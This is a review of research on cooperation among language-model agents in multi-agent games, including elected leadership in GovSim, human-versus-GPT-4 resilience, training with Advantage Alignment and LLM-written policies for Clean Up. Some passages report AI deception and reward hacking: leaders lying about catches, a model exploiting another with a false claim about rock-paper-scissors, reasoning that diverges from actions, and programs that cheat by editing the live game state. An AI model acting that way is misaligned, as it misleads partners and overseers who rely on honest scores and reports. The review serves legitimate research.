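*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim. Four of the eight agents stand as candidates, prompted to be altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. In each of six cycles, every candidate proposes a plan for the resource and the voters choose one. The plan isn't binding, since all agents still decide privately how much to take. Only the elected leader sees the true catches, and can lie when reporting them to the group. The stock also grows less predictably than in the original GovSim, because the program multiplies what is left by a random number between 1 and 3.

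Averaged over the experiments with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more in total and survived 128.6% longer than groups without a leader. The next table gives the figures for GPT-4o when the prompt asked agents to be honest.

| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived (of 6) | Runs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
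| Permanent leader, average of four types | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Permanent prosocial leader | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
| Permanent competitive leader | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

A permanent prosocial leader did better than elected ones. Elections beat permanent leaders only on average, and that average weights competitive and prosocial leaders equally. Voting therefore helps by protecting against a bad leader. Voters favoured prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes. This protection was weaker when the prompt allowed agents to lie. The total catch with GPT-4o then fell from 171 to 122 in groups whose candidates leaned competitive.

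The 55.4% can't be attributed to voting alone, because groups with elections also had written plans and several agents whose prompts asked them to care about the group, while groups without a leader had neither. Choosing the leader by lottery from the same four candidates would isolate the effect of the vote, but none of the study's three arrangements did this. The models were also one to two years old when the study appeared in April 2026.

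### People and GPT-4 in the same orchard

Unlike these experiments, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people with groups of GPT-4 agents in the same game, Commons Harvest. People moved their agents with a keyboard and saw the same limited part of the map as artificial agents do. For GPT-4, a program turned the view into symbols and then into a short written description.

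Each group shared six trees and up to 64 apples with a bot that harvested without restraint. At one, two or three points in an episode, the program also removed apples at random, each with a probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. It removed none from trees with only one apple left. These options made nine scenarios, which every group played in order of difficulty. Half of the groups could communicate, the people by voice messages of up to 10 seconds and the GPT-4 agents by messages of up to 50 words.

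The researchers scored resilience by comparing four measures against a baseline without disruptions: apples left, trees left, equality and how regularly agents ate. They combined the four scores with a harmonic mean, so one low score pulls the result down sharply. For example, three scores of 1 and one of 0.25 have a harmonic mean of 0.57, compared with an ordinary average of 0.81.

Human groups scored higher than GPT-4 groups throughout, and human scores hardly fell as the disruptions got worse. Human groups that could communicate scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. GPT-4 agents that couldn't communicate did much worse in the harder scenarios. Communication helped them considerably, but they still scored below humans. GPT-4 groups regularly exhausted the apples within 250 steps, so only human groups took a longer test of 1,000 steps with slower regrowth. At the end, about 60% of the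 trees were still standing and about 25% of the apples were left.

Two features of the design complicate the comparison. The scenarios always came in the same order, so practice may have hidden some of the effect of harsher disruptions on people. The study also measured all groups against the same baseline, so a group that always left more apples on the trees scored higher even if a disruption hurt it just as much. Neither feature would account for the empty orchards. The bigger limitation is that GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and the study doesn't show how a 2026 model would compare with people.

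### Hundreds of agents with ready-made strategies

Querying a model at every step limits how large a group can be. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having each model write its strategy in advance, first in words and then as a program. The program can respond to earlier rounds, but the model can't revise it during the game. The games are much simpler than Clean Up. They last 20 rounds, and in each round every player picks one of two actions, knowing only how many others cooperated earlier and, in one game, how much of the resource is left.

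The three games are a public goods game, a shared resource game, and a collective risk game in which disaster strikes unless at least half of the players contribute. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in all, half for a selfish user and half for one who cares about the group. Willis and colleagues tested mixtures of these strategies in groups of up to 256.

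They then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users who had earned more. The table shows where this process settled. Efficiency runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

| Game | Efficiency, groups of 4 | Efficiency, groups of 64 | Users with a group-minded prompt, groups of 4 | The same, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
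| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The public goods game shows why large groups do so badly. Each point contributed is doubled and shared equally among all n members, so the contributor gets back 2/n. The contributor therefore loses 0.5 points in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of group-minded users by chance, and these users earn a lot and attract imitators. If half of all users are group-minded, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but practically never in a group of 64.

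These results reflect the choices of imagined users as much as the behavior of the models. Real users may stay with a familiar product or not know what others earn, and deployed agents may be able to communicate. Willis and colleagues therefore describe the results as signs of risk rather than forecasts. Their agents also had no way to enforce cooperation, such as the contracts and mediators in *CoopEval*.

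### Strategy, wording, imitation or poor navigation?

An agent with weak spatial skills can look selfish because it contributes little, even though it isn't free-riding. Qwen3.5-4B took 324 steps to clear its first waste in OpenCleanup, and later picked up about 21 tools for each working one it obtained, when two are normally enough. Listing the effect of each action, as Guo and colleagues did, reduces the problem. GovSim and the strategies written in advance remove it altogether, but cooperation still often failed there, so poor navigation can't be the whole explanation. It may still matter on a map, which is why *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) treats Clean Up and Commons Harvest as spatial tasks. Guo and colleagues tested only groups of five. Running one agent alone in OpenHarvest would be a useful control, because if it also ate the last apple early, rivalry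 couldn't be the cause.

The wording of the prompt has a large effect on cooperation. In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's strategies cooperated 67% of the time when the model was prompted to show concern for the group and 9% when it was prompted to be selfish. To check that this didn't depend on one word, Willis and colleagues used four synonyms for each attitude. In nearly every case, the strategies for a word resembled those for its synonyms more than those for the opposite attitude. Curvo and colleagues translated the fishing scenario into Japanese and also replaced the fish with household rubbish that agents had to remove, keeping the mathematics the same. In OpenSocialJax's main tests, every agent was told that only its own apples counted, so the results show how models pursue that goal, not how they would behave without an assigned goal.

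Imitation of human text is harder to rule out. Overfished lakes and neighbours who won't clean up are common subjects in the writing models learn from, and the prompt for OpenCleanup calls its world "Clean Up", the name of the published game. Random rules prevent a model from recalling which tools to combine, but it could still recall how such stories usually go. A stricter test would keep the story and change the incentives. For example, apples could grow back on a timer, however many were left. A model that still spared the last apple would be following the story instead of the rules.

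The best evidence that language models play strategically comes from experiments that change only an agent's partners. Claude Opus 5.5 played OpenHarvest in two kinds of team, with the same maps, hidden rules and prompts. It stopped restraining its harvest sooner when its teammates were models that stripped the trees, so it was responding to what it saw, and it gave a sensible reason in its notes.

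A model's stated reason may not be its real one, however. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scored the actions, stated reasoning and messages of 11 models separately in 24 text-based games, and found cooperative actions alongside opportunistic reasoning. The best models matched or beat 50 human participants on results, but people were more consistent across the three measures. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models tested, scored the reasoning, and those scores still depend on what a model writes about itself. A more direct check would be to change the text and see whether the behaviour changes. For example, Guo and colleagues could delete a Claude agent's note about held-back apples, replay the next trial and see whether the agent leaves more apples on the tree.

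## What changes when language models are trained on these games or write the policies?

The language models that played OpenCleanup learned only through their notes. Researchers have also tried training a model's weights through play, and having a model write a program that plays in its place. Both approaches have raised scores a great deal. But in most of these experiments, either all agents received the same reward or all ran the same program, so no agent had a reason or an opportunity to defect.

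### Training small models to clean and harvest

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (August 2026), Yi Mao and Andrew Perrault trained four small models to play Clean Up and Commons Harvest in groups of seven and the cooking game Overcooked in pairs. Before training, the models scored zero in all three games when they chose one move at a time. In Clean Up, Qwen3-4B fired the cleaning beam in 95.8% of its decisions and stood still in the rest, so it never turned to face the waste.

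Training on single moves made this worse, raising the share of cleaning shots to 98.4%. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that an agent tries, and this model never tried turning. Nearly every episode also ended with the same score of zero, so the training had no better episodes to learn from.

Mao and Perrault therefore gave the models a menu of short tasks, such as "clean dirt at (4, 5)", and used ordinary code to work out the moves for each task. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the tasks from each game's source code. A fixed procedure then tried the tasks at random and derived rules for hiding those that couldn't succeed in the current situation.

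Each agent also had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed, shared model. In each training round, the agents played several episodes, and the method compared the team's total in each episode with the average. If four episodes yielded 60, 80, 100 and 120 apples, the average would be 90, so every agent would become more likely to repeat its choices from the last two episodes and less likely to repeat those from the first two.

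The table shows average team scores for Qwen3-4B.

| | Clean Up (apples) | Commons Harvest (apples) | Overcooked (soups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Untrained, single moves** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Untrained, with menu** | 0 | 77 | 0.2 |
| **Trained, one adapter for all agents** | 0.1 | 90 | 2.3 |
| **Trained, one adapter per agent** | 93 | 96 | 6.8 |

Most of the improvement in Commons Harvest came from the menu. In Clean Up, the agents needed training, and they also needed separate adapters because agents that shared one behaved alike and couldn't divide the work. Each row for trained agents comes from a single training run. Over five runs per model, the four models averaged 60 to 106 apples in Clean Up and 85 to 116 in Commons Harvest.

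Mao and Perrault compared the trained models only with untrained versions of the same small models, so their results don't show whether a small trained model plays better than a large untrained one. The scores of larger models in OpenCleanup and OpenHarvest don't show this either, because those games have different rules and group sizes.

### A shared reward removes the dilemma

Every agent in this study was trained on the team's total reward, so an apple was worth the same to an agent no matter which agent ate it. In the trained Clean Up team that Mao and Perrault examined, three agents ate apples, three cleaned and ate none, and the seventh hardly moved. With individual rewards, the three cleaners would have received nothing, and any of them could have gained by leaving the river to eat a single apple. The agents learned to play the game and divide the work, but the study did not test whether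 agents cooperate when defecting would increase their own reward.

The same applies to the restraint that the agents learned in Commons Harvest. Untrained agents with the menu emptied all six patches by about step 200, while trained agents kept two or three alive until the episode ended at step 400. About two agents harvested while the others waited, and the waiting agents gave up nothing because they received the same reward as the harvesters.

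A high team score doesn't show that agents work together. In one Overcooked kitchen, each cook could reach everything needed to make soup. One trained agent did most of the work, and the other chose to wait 72% of the time. When each agent was placed in the kitchen alone, one delivered four soups and the other delivered two. In a second kitchen, where the cooks had to pass ingredients across a counter, the trained pair delivered 7.6 soups on average, and neither agent could deliver any alone.

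### When each model keeps its own reward

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) kept the agents' rewards separate. They used three two-player games of ten rounds, all in text and without a map. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B. In the other two, the players divided items they might value differently.

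In one of these, Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins in each round. Each player sees only its own hand in rock-paper-scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points and the other values it at 1, so they have to exchange messages to find out who values the coins more. Each then asks for a number of coins. If the requests total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them.

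If both players are honest and leave the coins to whoever values them more, one gets 100 points and the other 0, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 or 5 points, for an average of 27.5. If only one is greedy and both are honest about their hands, the greedy player averages 52.5 and the other 25. A single round is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gains a player only 2.5 points, whether the partner cooperates (greed, 52.5 − 50) or defects (fear, 27.5 − 25), while the partner loses 25.

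Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning, in which copies of a model played each other and each maximised its own reward. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families became greedy in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they had cooperated more before training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then asked for all the coins.

The modified method was Advantage Alignment, the form of opponent shaping mentioned earlier. An advantage measures how much better an agent did from some round onwards than it did on average in comparable games. Ordinary training strengthens the agent's choice in round t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses this sum instead:

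A₁(t) + βγA₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …]

Here A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the added term. The term reinforces choices that help the partner if the agent has been doing well, and choices that hurt the partner if the agent has been doing badly.

Suppose that cooperating in the second round gives the agent an advantage of −0.5 and its partner an advantage of +2, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If the agent's advantage in the first round was +2, the sum is −0.5 + 0.45 × 2 × 1.8 = 1.12, so training makes cooperation more likely. If the agent's first-round advantage was −2, the sum is −2.12, so training makes cooperation less likely. The agent can therefore learn to reciprocate without a separate rule for detecting defection.

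The agents also played about half of their training games against older versions of themselves, but without the added term they still became greedy.

The next table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split, with the row agent's points first. The greedy agents had ordinary training, and the cooperative agents trained on the sum of both players' rewards.

| | Against greedy | Against cooperative | Against Advantage Alignment |
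|---|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 27.5, 27.5 | 50.6, 17.5 | 30.0, 26.2 |
| **Cooperative** | 17.5, 50.6 | 49.9, 49.9 | 37.1, 44.9 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2, 30.0 | 44.9, 37.1 | 41.6, 41.6 |

Greedy agents did very well against cooperative ones but gained little from agents trained with Advantage Alignment. The Advantage Alignment agents also took more than their share from unconditional cooperators.

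A harder test is to train a new agent to exploit a fixed one. Piche and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, and the small model began to exploit the large one after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model, running with low reasoning effort, accepted this. But when the fixed agent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the agent trained to exploit it learned to cooperate instead. In contrast, with ShapeLLM, the trained model taught its partner to accept exploitation.

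The method is still unreliable. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight training runs ended with greedy agents. If those two averaged 27.5 points, the other six averaged about 46, given the overall average of 41.6 in the table. When the researchers applied the same settings to another model, Olmo3, all three runs ended up producing malformed text. Training also requires access to the partner's rewards. With only two players, an agent always knows whom to punish, which isn't true in Clean Up or Commons Harvest.

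### Having a model write the program

Víctor Gallego tried a different approach in two 2026 papers, in which a language model writes the policy as a computer program. In the first, *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, the procedure for Clean Up and Gathering is a loop:

1. The model reads a description of the game and writes a function. The function takes the state of the game and an agent's number, and returns that agent's next action.
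2. Software checks the code for forbidden operations and runs it for 50 steps. If it fails, the model sees the error and tries again.
3. Ten agents all run the same function in episodes of 1,000 steps.
4. The model sees its code and the average reward per agent, then writes a better version. In one condition it also sees the group's efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace.

The function can read the whole map and call ready-made pathfinding code, so its agents don't get lost or have to guess what is out of view. The table shows efficiency, the group's total reward per step, for the first program and after three revisions. Efficiency can be negative because each use of the cleaning beam subtracts 1 point in this version of Clean Up.

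| Game and model | First program | Revised, reward only | Revised, with all measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |
| Clean Up, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Gathering, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Gathering, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |

Revision helped everywhere, while the extra measures made a clear difference only in Clean Up. According to Gallego, this is because a low reward in Clean Up can result from either too few cleaners or too many, and the reward alone doesn't show which. With too few, apples run out and sustainability is low. With too many, the cleaners lose reward by doing work that mostly benefits others, and equality is low.

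The programs fit this explanation. With all the measures, the model wrote code that assigned more cleaners as pollution rose, whereas with the reward alone it wrote a program in which only four of the ten agents could ever clean. But each condition had three runs, and Gemini's results in Clean Up overlapped (1.16 to 2.57 with the reward alone and 1.44 to 3.49 with all measures), so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

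### Programs that cheat

Gallego found no cheating in these runs. He then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. Each function receives the live game as an object in memory, and the safety check doesn't stop the function from changing that object.

One program made new apples appear at every step. The agent that ran it scored 999 points, while an honest agent with the same partners scored 17. The other agents could eat these apples too, so the group's efficiency reached 5.99, higher than any honest program achieved. Someone who looked only at the group measures would have mistaken this for excellent cooperation.

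Another program disabled the other nine agents. This raised the cheater's score from 17 to 103 when the other agents only collected apples. When they also cleaned the river, the cheater gained nothing, scoring 103 instead of 104, because it had disabled the agents whose cleaning kept the apples growing.

### Searching over the whole procedure

In the first paper, Gallego designed the prompt and the feedback by hand. In the second, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, he had Claude Opus 4.6 do this. It could also edit the library of ready-made functions and the number of revisions, but not the game or the scoring. After each edit, another model wrote new programs, and the edit was kept only if the best program scored higher on held-out episodes. The goal was to maximize either the group's efficiency or the return of the worst-off agent.

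The table shows averages for Clean Up with ten agents. Equality can fall below 0 when some agents have negative returns.

| Model writing the programs | Goal of the search | Efficiency | Equality | Worst-off agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No search | 1.93 | 0.17 | −159 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
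| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No search | 0.86 | −0.02 | −151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Efficiency | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

An existing method that improves only the prompt reached an efficiency of 1.34 with Gemini and 1.04 with Claude, using a similar number of test games. In Gathering, with four agents, the full search raised efficiency to about 2.5 with both models. Equality was also high in Gathering, although it was not the goal, because no agent has to do work that earns it no reward.

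In Clean Up, the best program for efficiency always assigned cleaning to the lowest-numbered agents and called on more of them as pollution rose. The best program for raising the worst-off agent's return rotated the work. Three of the ten agents cleaned at a time and the roles shifted by one agent every 50 steps, so each agent was assigned to clean for 300 of the 1,000 steps. Claude's instructions for the search did not mention rotation, but Claude added a scheme for sharing the work fairly in all four runs that targeted the worst-off agent's return and in none of the four that targeted efficiency.

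### What if one agent changes its program?

The model that wrote the programs was told to maximise the reward per agent, but any change it made applied to all ten agents, so it could not let one agent free-ride while the other nine cleaned. Maximising the average reward of ten identical programs is the same as maximising the group's total, so this set-up removes the dilemma much as a shared reward does. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* acknowledges this and describes cooperation here as "a joint-optimization outcome, not an equilibrium under individual rationality".

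The program with fixed cleaners fails even a very weak test of individual rationality, because its worst-off agent lost 211 points per episode on average. An agent free to change its own program could avoid this loss by standing still, as long as no other agent fined it.

Rotation is more attractive because even the worst-off agent earned 290 points. But an agent might earn still more by skipping its turns. As an invented example, suppose an agent on duty would fire the cleaning beam 100 times, and the group would harvest 600 fewer apples without this work. If the ten agents share that loss equally, the agent that skips its duty saves 100 points and loses 60, so it is 40 points better off, even before counting any apples it picks in the time it saves. Each of the others loses 60 points. If all ten skipped their turns, the apples would stop growing. The rotating program assigns duties by the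 clock and the agents' numbers, so the others would not respond by withholding their own work.

Gallego did not test such a change with an honest program. A researcher could do so by fixing nine copies of the program and asking a model to write a tenth that maximizes only its own return. If the tenth agent earned more than the copy it replaced, ten copies of the original program would not be an equilibrium. Piche and colleagues ran a similar test, training exploiters against fixed agents, but with only two players.

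A company that runs all ten agents can install the same program on each, so it doesn't need an equilibrium. The case where each agent has a different owner, who can rewrite only that agent's program, is untested.
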